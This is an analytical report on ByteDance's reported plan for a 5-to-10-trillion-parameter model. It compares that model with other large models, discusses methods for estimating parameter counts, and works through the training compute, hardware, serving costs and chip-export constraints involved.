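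字母AI wrote that, according to the paper, the method saves computation and gives better results. The paper's claims are more modest on both points. Cola2 averaged 60.1 on eight tests, compared with 66.3 for Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, and 75.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. It scored higher than Llama on two of the eight. Halving the number of items to generate should reduce the outline network's work, but Guo and colleagues note that speed also depends on the decoder and the hardware, and that achieving the theoretical saving in practice will need more engineering.

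The commentary also repeated the paper's statement that Llama had used over 43 times as much training text as Cola2. It left out that Guo and colleagues initialised Cola2's decoder from Qwen3-4B-Base, which Alibaba had already trained. The paper lists about 36 trillion training tokens for a larger Qwen3 model, so Cola2's own 346 billion are only a small part of the text behind its results.

The paper's main text does not mention a 10-trillion-parameter model, and it presents Cola2 as a research project of the Seedance team. 字母AI did not cite a document or a person connecting Cola2 to such a model. It argued that Zeng's approach suits Zhang's plans because she believes in scale, while he wants a very large model and favours long-term work. That may be true, but many people who build large models believe in scale.

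The best argument for a connection is in the paper's closing pages, where Guo and colleagues suggest that the compressed representation could one day link text with images and video. ByteDance reportedly wants its next model to handle all three in one network. But 字母AI noted that Tencent and Alibaba were moving in the same direction, so the shared goal is not specific evidence of a connection to this method.

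The timing is also awkward, because the Financial Times reported that pre-training was under way eleven weeks before the date on the paper. Seed had the basic idea by then, since an earlier version, Cola DLM, had come out in May, but Guo and colleagues found that it generated text poorly and blamed its decoder. They describe even the improved model as "far from convergence", meaning that more training would still improve it, and say that only larger models and longer runs can show how good the method could become. ByteDance would have taken a very large risk by choosing such an untested design for its most expensive model. Neither Xiang Liang nor Shen Ke, the two people LatePost named as running the project, is among Cola2's seven authors.

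## How the reported size compares with other models

By early August 2026, four Chinese companies had each released a model with more than 1.5 trillion parameters and disclosed its size. The figures for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are outsiders' estimates. The last two columns of the table compare each model's size with the Financial Times's upper limit of 10 trillion parameters for ByteDance's model and with LatePost's minimum of 5 trillion.

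| Model | Developer | Basis | Total parameters | Active parameters | 10 trillion would be | 5 trillion would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | disclosed | 1.6 trillion | – | 6.3 times as large | 3.1 times |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | disclosed | 1.6 trillion | – | 6.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | disclosed | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.2 times | 2.1 times |
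| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | disclosed | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | estimate | about 5 trillion | unknown | 2 times | the same size |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | estimate | about 8 trillion | unknown | 1.25 times | 0.6 times |

Palyekar gave only total parameter counts for V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0. Alibaba included both the total and active counts in the name of its downloadable model, which NVIDIA gives in full as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The two estimates come from the Financial Times, which called them industry estimates.

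At either size, ByteDance's model would be larger than any of the four Chinese models. Most headlines instead compared it with Mythos, whose size is only a guess.

### Two estimates for one model

The guess is also in doubt because Anthropic, when it launched the two models in June 2026, described Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The safeguards are separate AI systems that check each request. If a request to Fable 5 concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic's early data showed that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the others Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

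Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore cannot have 5 trillion and 8 trillion parameters respectively. At most one of the estimates can be right. Counting the safeguards would not explain the difference, since the extra systems would make Fable the larger of the two. ByteDance's upper limit is twice the size of Anthropic's best model of the time if the 5 trillion estimate is used, and a quarter larger if the 8 trillion estimate is used.

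The larger estimate may have been meant for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April to a limited group of organisations that defend software against attack, though no source connects the 8 trillion figure to that model. Its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cost less than half as much to use, which would make sense if the Preview had about 8 trillion parameters and they had about 5 trillion. But a company can also cut its prices because its hardware or software has improved.

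A third figure, 10 trillion parameters for "Claude Mythos 5", had circulated earlier in 2026. Ainauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* summarised a report of that figure by the website Geeky Gadgets, and noted that no announcement or technical paper from Anthropic supported it. If that figure were right, ByteDance's model would at most equal Mythos in size.

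### How outsiders estimate size

One common method of estimating a model's size starts from its price per token, because larger models generally cost more to run. Thompson, who publishes estimates of model sizes, uses price as one of several signals and checks them against each other and against open models.

Fable 5's size can be roughly estimated by comparing its price with Kimi K3's. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, while Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15. If size scaled with price, Fable 5 would be about 3.3 times the size of Kimi K3, or about 9.3 trillion parameters. This assumes the same profit margin, hardware efficiency and share of active parameters for both models, none of which is likely. Price also can't explain why the industry estimates differ, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same.

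Another method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Li (2026) observes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but can recall the year an obscure university opened only if that fact is stored in its parameters. Earlier research suggests that a parameter holds only about two to four bits of such knowledge, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

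Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models of known size. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count:

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li asks it the same questions and uses the line to convert its score into a size. Fable 5 answered 80.5% correctly, which corresponds to about 3.5 trillion parameters. Li did not list a separate result for Mythos 5.

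Because the line relates the score to the logarithm of the parameter count, a small difference in score changes the size estimate a lot. A score of about 83% would have put Fable 5 at 5 trillion parameters, and about 86% would have put it at 8 trillion. Li gives a 90% prediction interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, which includes the Financial Times's two estimates and the 10-trillion rumour.

The 3.5 trillion figure may be too low, because models that often decline to answer get lower scores even if they know the facts. This method gives Claude Opus 4.8 only about 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.6 about 1.3 trillion, a drop that Li attributes to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. Fable 5 may also refuse often. However, the largest open model on Li's line had 1.6 trillion parameters, so any estimate above that assumes the line continues straight.

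The method has already given very different answers for the same model. The first version of Li's paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found two main problems:

- About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. In a quarter of the questions about researchers, for instance, at least two well-cited people shared the name.
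- The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative score for a level of difficulty to zero, although the paper said that it did not. Small models guess wrongly a lot, so they benefited most. This made the line too flat, and on a flat line a slightly higher score corresponds to a much larger model.

After correcting both, Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Li's revised version, which removes 89 faulty questions and no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence do not regard their figure as the true size. They take the gap between the estimates as a sign that the method depends too much on small choices, though they consider the idea behind it sound.

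The estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5 could still be close. But if it was based on prices, its uncertainty is more than a factor of two, according to Li, and the knowledge test is even less precise. If Li's interval for Fable 5 is correct, a 10-trillion-parameter model could be anywhere from slightly smaller than Anthropic's to nine times as large.

### Why the total can mislead

Comparing two disclosed totals can mislead too, because models activate very different shares of their parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an early mixture-of-experts model that activates 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%, for each token. Kimi K3 activates 3.7%. A 10-trillion-parameter model would activate 2.8 trillion parameters per token at Mixtral's share and about 370 billion at Kimi K3's, so two models of that size could differ more than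 sevenfold in the arithmetic they need per token.

The largest recent models differ less in the share of parameters they activate. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes Moonshot's previous model, which had 1 trillion parameters and activated 32 billion, or 3.2%. Qwen3.8-Max activates 4.0%. If ByteDance stayed within that range, its model would have about 320 to 400 billion active parameters at a total of 10 trillion, or about 160 to 200 billion at a total of 5 trillion. By comparison, Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters.

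ByteDance could also activate a smaller share of the model's parameters. With 1% of 10 trillion active, the model would need about as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K3. A 10-trillion-parameter model with 2% active would need about as much as a 5-trillion-parameter model with 4% active. The gap between LatePost's figure and the Financial Times's may therefore matter less for the cost of each answer than it seems, although the larger model would need twice the memory.

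Developers' descriptions can also make models harder to compare. Moonshot AI says that it made Kimi K3 sparser, meaning that a smaller part of the model is active at a time, and notes that K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts. But the share of parameters that are active rose from 3.2% in Kimi K2 to 3.7% in K3. Moonshot also says that the new design and better training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into ability. If that is right, K3 improved on K2 by more than its total parameter count suggests, and parameter counts for 2025 and 2026 models are not directly comparable.

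The total still matters because, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the amount of knowledge a model can store depends on all its parameters, not only the active ones. Li's results support this. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size accounted for 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, and active size for 41%.

A model with far fewer parameters can therefore do well at some tasks and fall behind at others. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, which would make it about 27 times smaller than ByteDance's reported upper limit. In November, it ranked first or second among the open models in its comparison on most coding and agent tests, though all but one of the others had more active parameters. It was well behind the best of them in advanced science and answered far fewer factual questions. A model with fewer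 total parameters would be expected to recall fewer facts.

If ByteDance mainly wants a model that knows more, the total parameter count is the right number to compare. Comparing speed or cost would require active parameter counts, which the industry estimates for Anthropic's models don't include either.

### The race for size in 2026

Chinese models were quickly getting larger before the August stories. Moonshot released the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 later became the largest, and Palyekar noted that several other Chinese companies had also passed a trillion parameters.

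Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, according to SemiAnalysis, released its parameters on 27 July. Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August, as *The Batch* reported in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It was about seven times the size of Qwen3.5, which Alibaba had released in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). The two stories about ByteDance followed within a week.

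Moonshot's models are a reasonable guide to how fast the largest Chinese models are growing, since by the company's own count they had been the largest open models in nine of the previous twelve months. Its Kimi models grew 2.8-fold between July 2025 and July 2026. If the largest Chinese models kept growing at that rate, they would reach 5 trillion parameters around February 2027 and 10 trillion around October 2027. Two models are very little evidence for a trend, though, and shortages of chips or data could slow growth.

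ByteDance's model is very unlikely to come out before early 2027. By this calculation, a 5-trillion-parameter model would then be about the same size as its competitors' models, while a 10-trillion-parameter model would be about eight months ahead of them. Only the larger model would give ByteDance the clear lead that, according to 陈 and 高, it wanted.

The Financial Times also cited people in the industry, according to 智东西, as saying that several Chinese laboratories were training models on the scale of Fable 5, and that ByteDance was making one of the most aggressive bets among them. 智东西 did not name the other laboratories. How big a step this would be depends on the size of Fable 5. The new models would be almost twice as large as Kimi K3 if Fable 5 has 5 trillion parameters, but only 25% larger if Li's figure of 3.5 trillion is right, which would be an ordinary next step for a company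 that already has a model of Kimi K3's size.

Outside China, 陈 and 高 wrote, Elon Musk's company xAI had enlarged the model underlying its Grok chatbot from 500 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and had said that the next generation would have 6 trillion. That generation would be four times as large as the current one, a slightly bigger jump than from Kimi K3 to 10 trillion. ByteDance's model would be two-thirds larger than xAI's planned model if it had 10 trillion parameters, but smaller if it had 5 trillion. 陈 and 高 added that OpenAI and Anthropic were also rumoured to be planning larger models, and described building bigger as the industry consensus. The American models may therefore be well above the sizes in the table by the time ByteDance finishes.

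Kimi K3 appears to have remained the largest Chinese model of disclosed size into early December. None of the unnamed laboratories is known to have announced a model on the scale the Financial Times described.

### Open and closed models

智东西 noted that ByteDance keeps most of its large models closed, whereas Alibaba and Tencent publish many of theirs. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3 under its own licence.

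Alibaba had also kept its largest models closed until Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" tier with downloadable parameters. It released the parameters within a week of unveiling the model. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the open version handles only text, while the version Alibaba sells access to also accepts images and video, and the open version does not support the full million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

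Kimi K3 is open, but it is so large that Moonshot recommends running it on systems with at least 64 AI chips. Companies and universities with enough hardware can run it, but almost nobody can do so on a home computer.

ByteDance has less reason to publish its models. Its cloud division, Volcano Engine, is China's largest seller of access to AI models, with about half the market, according to 陈 and 高. Competitors could run an open model on their own servers and sell access to it for less. LatePost did not say whether the very large model would be open, and other outlets' accounts of the Financial Times story don't mention it either. ByteDance's past practice suggests the model would be closed.

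In that case outsiders might never learn its size. Anyone can count the parameters in Kimi K3's files, but with a closed model the public depends on what the developer discloses. Li's test would not settle whether ByteDance had built a 5-trillion or a 10-trillion model, because doubling the size raises the expected score by only about 5 percentage points. An estimate of 10 trillion would be consistent with anything from about 3 to 32 trillion. Unless ByteDance published the number, the public would have only industry estimates, as it does for Mythos.

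The Chinese government could also restrict who may use the model. The Next Web wrote in August that China had weighed curbing overseas access to its best models, but did not specify which models or how. No decision appears to have followed by early December. Such a rule could have little effect on Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, since anyone abroad who has downloaded the parameters can keep using them, but it could stop Moonshot and Alibaba from publishing their next models. To restrict a closed model from ByteDance, the government would only have to order the company to turn away foreign customers.

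## What training 10 trillion parameters would take

ByteDance has not disclosed its model's design or the amount of training data, so any estimate of the training requirements has to assume both. Under one plausible set of assumptions, 20,000 chips could finish pre-training in a little over four months. With four times as much data, the same chips would take about 17 months. If the model used all 10 trillion parameters on every token, they would take 12 years.

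### Memory

A parameter stored at 8 bits takes up one byte, so 10 trillion of them fill 10 terabytes. At 4 bits they fill 5 terabytes. Training needs far more memory than that, because the training program keeps several numbers for each parameter. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter's value, rounded to 16 bits for fast calculation
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the number that shows which way to adjust it
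- 4 bytes for a more exact copy of the value, so that tiny adjustments don't vanish in the rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which smooth out the adjustments

Ten trillion parameters therefore need about 160 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H800, the chip used in most of ByteDance's published tests, has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters would fill about 2,000 chips before any computation began. LatePost's minimum of 5 trillion parameters would fill about 1,000.

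Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results produced as text passes through the network. The program saves them to calculate the gradients later. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that ByteDance uses for most of its large mixture-of-experts training. Its tests on two smaller open models imply that activations took up roughly half the memory in one and three-fifths in the other. The system saves only the activations that take a lot of computation to recalculate. It recalculates the rest when needed, mostly while the chips would otherwise be waiting for data. This cut the memory for activations by 46% and 57%, and changed the training speed by less than 0.5%. If a 10-trillion-parameter model had similar proportions, it would need about 3,000 chips just to fit in memory.

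### Computation

A run uses tens of thousands of chips mainly because of the amount of arithmetic. The usual rule for estimating it is

FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradients takes about four more.

If ByteDance's model has 300 billion active parameters, or 3% of its total, and trains on 50 trillion tokens, it would need 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would finish in about 130 days, within the three to six months that the Financial Times gave as typical for pre-training.

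| Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 20,000 chips | Chips for a six-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 50 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | 130 days | 14,000 |
| 300 billion | 200 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 520 days | 57,000 |
| 370 billion (Kimi K3's share) | 50 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 160 days | 18,000 |
| 370 billion (Kimi K3's share) | 200 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 640 days | 70,000 |
| 10 trillion (dense) | 50 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ | 12 years | 476,000 |
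| 10 trillion (dense) | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 48 years | 1.9 million |

The model's design has the largest effect on how much computation training needs. A dense model would need 33 times as much as the first example, which rules it out for almost any company. Among designs with a realistic active share, the amount of data matters more than the exact share. The 200 trillion token figure comes from Zhu Wenjia's December talk. According to 邓 and 张, he cited industry speculation that the leading American laboratories' pre-training data may be approaching that amount.

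ByteDance probably wouldn't let a run last 520 days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a company could get a better result by starting later. Training on 200 trillion tokens in nine months would take about 38,000 chips.

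The smaller model LatePost described would be much easier to train. With 5 trillion parameters, the same active share as Kimi K3, and 50 trillion training tokens, it would take 80 days on 20,000 chips.

All these durations assume that the chips run at about 40% of the H800's theoretical maximum speed. ByteDance's published results are lower. When Jin and colleagues trained a 352-billion-parameter model, 240 chips ran at 32% of the maximum and 1,440 chips at 28%. At those rates, the 130-day run would take 162 to 189 days. ByteDance has had more than a year to improve its software since then, and newer chips are faster.

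A production run in the same paper suggests a bigger problem. ByteDance trained a model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, on more than 10,000 chips "for months". By the rule above, 10,000 H800s running at 28% of their maximum speed would process about 2 trillion tokens a day, so even two months would cover about 120 trillion. Jin and colleagues describe the training data as "multi-trillion tokens", which sounds like much less.

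They don't name the chip used in that run. It may have been the H20, a slower Nvidia chip they also tested, whose theoretical maximum is about a seventh of the H800's. The run may also have lost a lot of time to interruptions. Either way, it seems to have taken several times as long as the simple calculation for H800s gives, so 130 days is closer to a best case than a forecast.

### Known training runs

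Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 2.5 × 10²⁵ for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. The first example in the table would need about four times as much compute as GPT-4 or Doubao-pro. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ByteDance model with 300 billion active parameters would need less than Grok 4 did, even if it were trained on 200 trillion tokens.

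ByteDance could therefore train one of the world's largest models without an unusually large amount of computation. The leading American runs of 2026 may be much larger than any known run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4, released in July 2025, a leading run a year later would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 28 times as much as the first example.

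GPT-4 also allows a rough check on the assumed chip speed. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. Together with Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute, this implies that the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed, close to ByteDance's published figures. But Epoch AI worked out its estimate from the hardware and the duration, so the result partly reflects the speed it assumed.

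The closest comparison is Kimi K3. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had trained it on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several of Bloomberg's sources said these were H200s, a more powerful chip in the same family as the H800. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement. It would not say which chips it had provided.

The reports don't include K3's training time or the amount of text used. Training K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on 50 trillion tokens would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 45 days on 20,000 chips at the assumed speed. With 300 billion active parameters, ByteDance's model would need nearly three times as many chips to train on the same data in the same time.

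Moonshot may have used more than the 20,000 chips for K3. A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that it also had access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot's disclosures point to a second, unnamed chip supplier.

ByteDance would also need chips for work other than the main run, such as trials, failed experiments and post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, this other work takes most of the research computing budget at the companies it studied, including OpenAI and the Chinese developer MiniMax. A company with only 20,000 chips would have to stop nearly everything else to use them all on one model for four months.

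### Dividing the model among the chips

At 16 bytes per parameter, one 80-gigabyte chip can hold only 5 billion parameters, so the developer has to split a 10-trillion-parameter model into thousands of pieces. ByteDance's MegaScale-MoE system first divides a model by layer. One group of chips handles the first few layers and passes its results to the next group. The 352-billion-parameter model used 15 such groups.

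The eight chips in a machine then share each layer. For the attention part, each chip processes a different stretch of the text. Each chip also holds a few complete experts. Many copies of this arrangement work on different text at the same time, and they combine their gradients after each step to stay identical.

An older method slices every expert into strips and gives each chip one strip. Jin and colleagues found two problems with it. Chips calculate inefficiently with narrow strips, and adding more chips hardly changes the amount of data each one has to exchange.

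A 10-trillion-parameter model would strain even ByteDance's arrangement. If it had 100 layers, slightly more than Kimi K3's 93, each would hold about 100 billion parameters and need 1.6 terabytes of memory for training. A machine with eight H800s has 0.64 terabytes. MegaScale-MoE can spread the exact copies of the parameters and the running averages over all the copies of the model, which would leave about 0.4 terabytes per layer on each machine. That would fit, but with little room for activations. Spreading each layer over several machines would free more room, but the connections between machines are much slower than those between chips in the same machine.

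### Communication between experts

The experts that the router picks for a token may be on any of the chips that share the layer. In every layer, the chips have to send the token's data to those experts and send the results back, and the same happens in reverse when the program calculates the gradients. In one of ByteDance's internal models, communication took up 43.6% of the forward pass time and 32% of the total training time.

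MegaScale-MoE mostly deals with this by communicating and calculating at the same time. It splits the data into small tiles, and a chip starts on the first tile while the others are still arriving. This shortened each training step by 7% to 13% in tests on six models. The system also sends gradients between machines as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which halves the traffic. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss was almost the same with either format.

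Communication can only disappear into the background if it takes less time than the calculations. For the experts, Jin and colleagues derive the approximate ratio

computation time ÷ communication time ≈ 1.5 × expert width × link speed ÷ chip speed

where the width is the number of neurons in the expert's middle layer. A ratio above 1 means that the chips can, in principle, hide all the communication. The number of experts does not appear in the formula. Jin and colleagues conclude that a developer can keep adding experts without losing efficiency, as long as each expert is wide enough.

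The experts in ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model are 14,336 neurons wide. At the link and chip speeds that the paper lists for the H800, the ratio of calculation time to communication time is about 8.7. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and notes that K3 and several other recent open models use experts only 3,072 neurons wide. For those, the ratio is about 1.9. If the links between machines carried an eighth as much data as those inside one, the ratios would fall to 1.1 and 0.23, and communication for the narrower experts would take about four times as long as the calculations. These figures are rough because neither chips nor links reach their listed speeds in practice.

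ByteDance therefore faces a trade-off in its choice of experts. A few wide experts would suit its existing system, but each token would pass through more parameters, so training would need more arithmetic. Many narrow experts would keep the active share low but make communication harder to overlap with computation. Moonshot reduced the traffic in K3 by compressing each token's data to half the size that K2 used before sending it to the experts. Chen and colleagues point out that this let K3 use 16 experts per token instead of 8 without sending more data.

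### ByteDance's published results

Jin and colleagues compared MegaScale-MoE with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software. On 1,440 H800s, MegaScale-MoE trained the 352-billion-parameter model at 1.41 million tokens per second, 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM. At that speed it would process a trillion tokens in 8.2 days, compared with 15.5 days for Megatron-LM. They used a version of Megatron-LM that was several months old, so the newest version may have been closer in speed.

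Adding chips while keeping the amount of text per training step fixed made each chip less productive, because the groups of chips on the assembly line sat idle for longer. When the amount of text increased along with the number of chips, training speed grew almost in proportion. A larger cluster therefore has to process more text per step to stay efficient, but beyond some point, increasing that amount makes training less effective.

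The paper also states that MegaScale-MoE can train models with trillions of parameters and run a single job on more than 10,000 chips. But the largest model for which it gives performance figures has 352 billion parameters, and a 10-trillion-parameter model would be 28 times that size. ByteDance had much of the necessary software by 2025, but it has not shown how well that software works at that scale.

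*MegaScale-Omni* (2026) describes a newer ByteDance production system for training multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. Multimodal data makes the training workload more uneven, because a short question may be a few dozen tokens long and a video many thousands. The system would be useful if ByteDance's next model combines language, code, images and speech in one network, as 字母AI reported.

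### Uneven experts

Some experts naturally receive more tokens than others. All the chips that share a layer have to finish before the next layer can start, so the busiest chip determines how long the layer takes. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so each expert should ideally receive one token in 56.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the loss when the router sends too many tokens to some experts. ByteDance also limits how many tokens each chip accepts and drops the excess. It measures balance per chip rather than per expert, because an expert that receives many tokens does no harm if the others on its chip receive few.

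However, the penalty becomes very hard to tune with hundreds of experts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If it is too weak, some experts sit idle, and if it is too strong, tokens go to unsuitable experts. Moonshot replaced the penalty with a direct calculation. After each batch, the training program uses the router's scores to calculate how much it would have had to raise or lower each expert's scores to give that expert exactly its share of tokens, then applies the correction to the next batch. Moonshot also reserves a few duplicate experts to take over work from overloaded chips.

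Uneven routing also affects memory, because a chip that suddenly receives many tokens has to store more activations and may run out of space. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) is a system designed to control such fluctuations when training mixture-of-experts models on more than 10,000 chips.

### Loss spikes and low precision

In a very large network, values go through a long chain of multiplications and can grow out of control, which makes the loss jump suddenly. Engineers may then have to go back to a saved version of the model and change the data or settings before they continue. Kimi K3's designers added steps that rescale values to a standard size and used an activation function that caps very large values.

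Images can cause similar trouble. When Moonshot started K3's image component from an existing image model, gradients spiked frequently. Training the component from scratch was more stable and worked as well in tests, according to notes on Moonshot AI's technical report.

Low-precision arithmetic makes such runaway values more likely to cause problems. Nvidia's H800 calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but an 8-bit format covers a much narrower range. Jin and colleagues found that one common operation inside the experts greatly increased the spread of values. They solved this by scaling the numbers separately for each token, so that an extreme value in one would not reduce the precision of other tokens' values, and by doing one multiplication later in the calculation. With these changes, a 35-billion-parameter model trained from scratch had nearly the same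 loss at 8 bits as at 16, and so did a 176-billion-parameter model trained further from an earlier checkpoint. These results are encouraging for ByteDance, but small errors could build up differently in a much larger model or over a longer run.

### Hardware failures

More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours of use, or nearly six years, a group of 20,000 chips would have a failure every two and a half hours on average, and a group of 57,000 would have one every 53 minutes. A single failure usually stops the whole run, because the other chips need the failed chip's results.

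The developer regularly saves checkpoints so that it can restart from the latest one after a failure. For a 10-trillion-parameter model, the exact copies of the parameters and the running averages alone would take up about 120 terabytes in each checkpoint. If each failure wasted 15 minutes, including the work done since the last checkpoint, the run on 20,000 chips would lose almost a tenth of its time and the run on 57,000 chips more than a fifth. Adding chips therefore shortens a run by less than the basic calculation implies, unless the developer also recovers faster. ByteDance has experience recovering from failures. Its months-long run on more than 10,000 chips restarted several times, and the training loss kept falling.

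### The cost of serving the model

After training, the developer can discard the running averages and gradients and store each parameter in fewer bits. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3's parameters at 4 bits each, or about 1.4 terabytes in total. Chen and colleagues found that K3 did not fit on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips but did fit on one with eight B300s, which have more memory. Ten trillion parameters at 4 bits would take three of these B300 machines. If ByteDance used 80-gigabyte chips, it would need at least 63 just to store one copy.

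It would need more memory for conversations, since a model stores information about all the text it is working with. Chen and colleagues tested K3 on recorded sessions of a coding agent, in which the typical request contained 142,000 tokens. On the machine with eight B300s, total output stopped growing once more than about eight sessions ran at once, because the machine ran out of room for this information and had to keep reprocessing the text. For this kind of work, K3 needed roughly one of Nvidia's most advanced chips per session.

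Size also limits speed. When a model serves many users at once, their tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read almost every parameter from memory for each new token. An H800 reads about 3.4 terabytes per second. If 128 of them shared a 5-terabyte model, each reading would take about 11 milliseconds, so no user could get more than about 87 tokens a second. Methods that guess several tokens at once can raise that limit, while communication between the chips lowers it. Each reading serves everyone in the batch, so the cost per user falls as the batch grows.

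K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which gives a rough idea of what ByteDance might have to charge. If the price rose in proportion to active parameters, a 10-trillion-parameter model with the same share of active parameters as K3 would cost about $11 for input and $53 for output, close to what Anthropic charges for Fable 5. With 300 billion active parameters, it would cost about $9 and $43. Profit margins and hardware differ between companies, so the real price could be well outside this range.

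Serving ByteDance's many users would be the bigger difficulty. TMTPost reported that ByteDance's Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. Answering a request takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. With 300 billion active parameters, handling one day of this traffic would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than training the model on 50 trillion tokens. Just 1% of the traffic would occupy about 31,000 chips running at the speed assumed for training. Servers can avoid some of this work by reusing results for text they have already processed, but generating new tokens uses chips less efficiently than training does.

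ByteDance would therefore probably keep the full model for difficult tasks and customers who pay for it, and give most Doubao users a smaller one.

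## ByteDance's chips, money and staff

ByteDance can easily afford to train a 10-trillion-parameter model, but getting the chips is harder. A six-month training run would take roughly 14,000 to 57,000 chips, depending mainly on the amount of data. ByteDance has never published how many it has. The United States limits which chips the company can buy and, since November 2026, which it can rent. Nobody has reported where ByteDance is training the model or on what hardware.

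### Nvidia chips in China

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Until January 2026 it also normally refused licences for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), then replaced the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the US government also collects a 25% tariff because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

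After that, the obstacle was the Chinese government. In May, it still hadn't allowed Chinese companies to import H200s, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

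The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported on 19 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) attributed the figure to the Financial Times, so both articles probably rely on the same report. ByteDance's share was about half the test order of 20,000 that it was planning in December 2025, according to *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025).

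If 20,000 chips could pre-train the model in 130 days, 10,000 would need about 260 days. Epoch AI estimates that a run stops making economic sense after nine months, which is slightly longer than that. A run that started in mid-August on these chips alone would occupy all of them until early May 2027.

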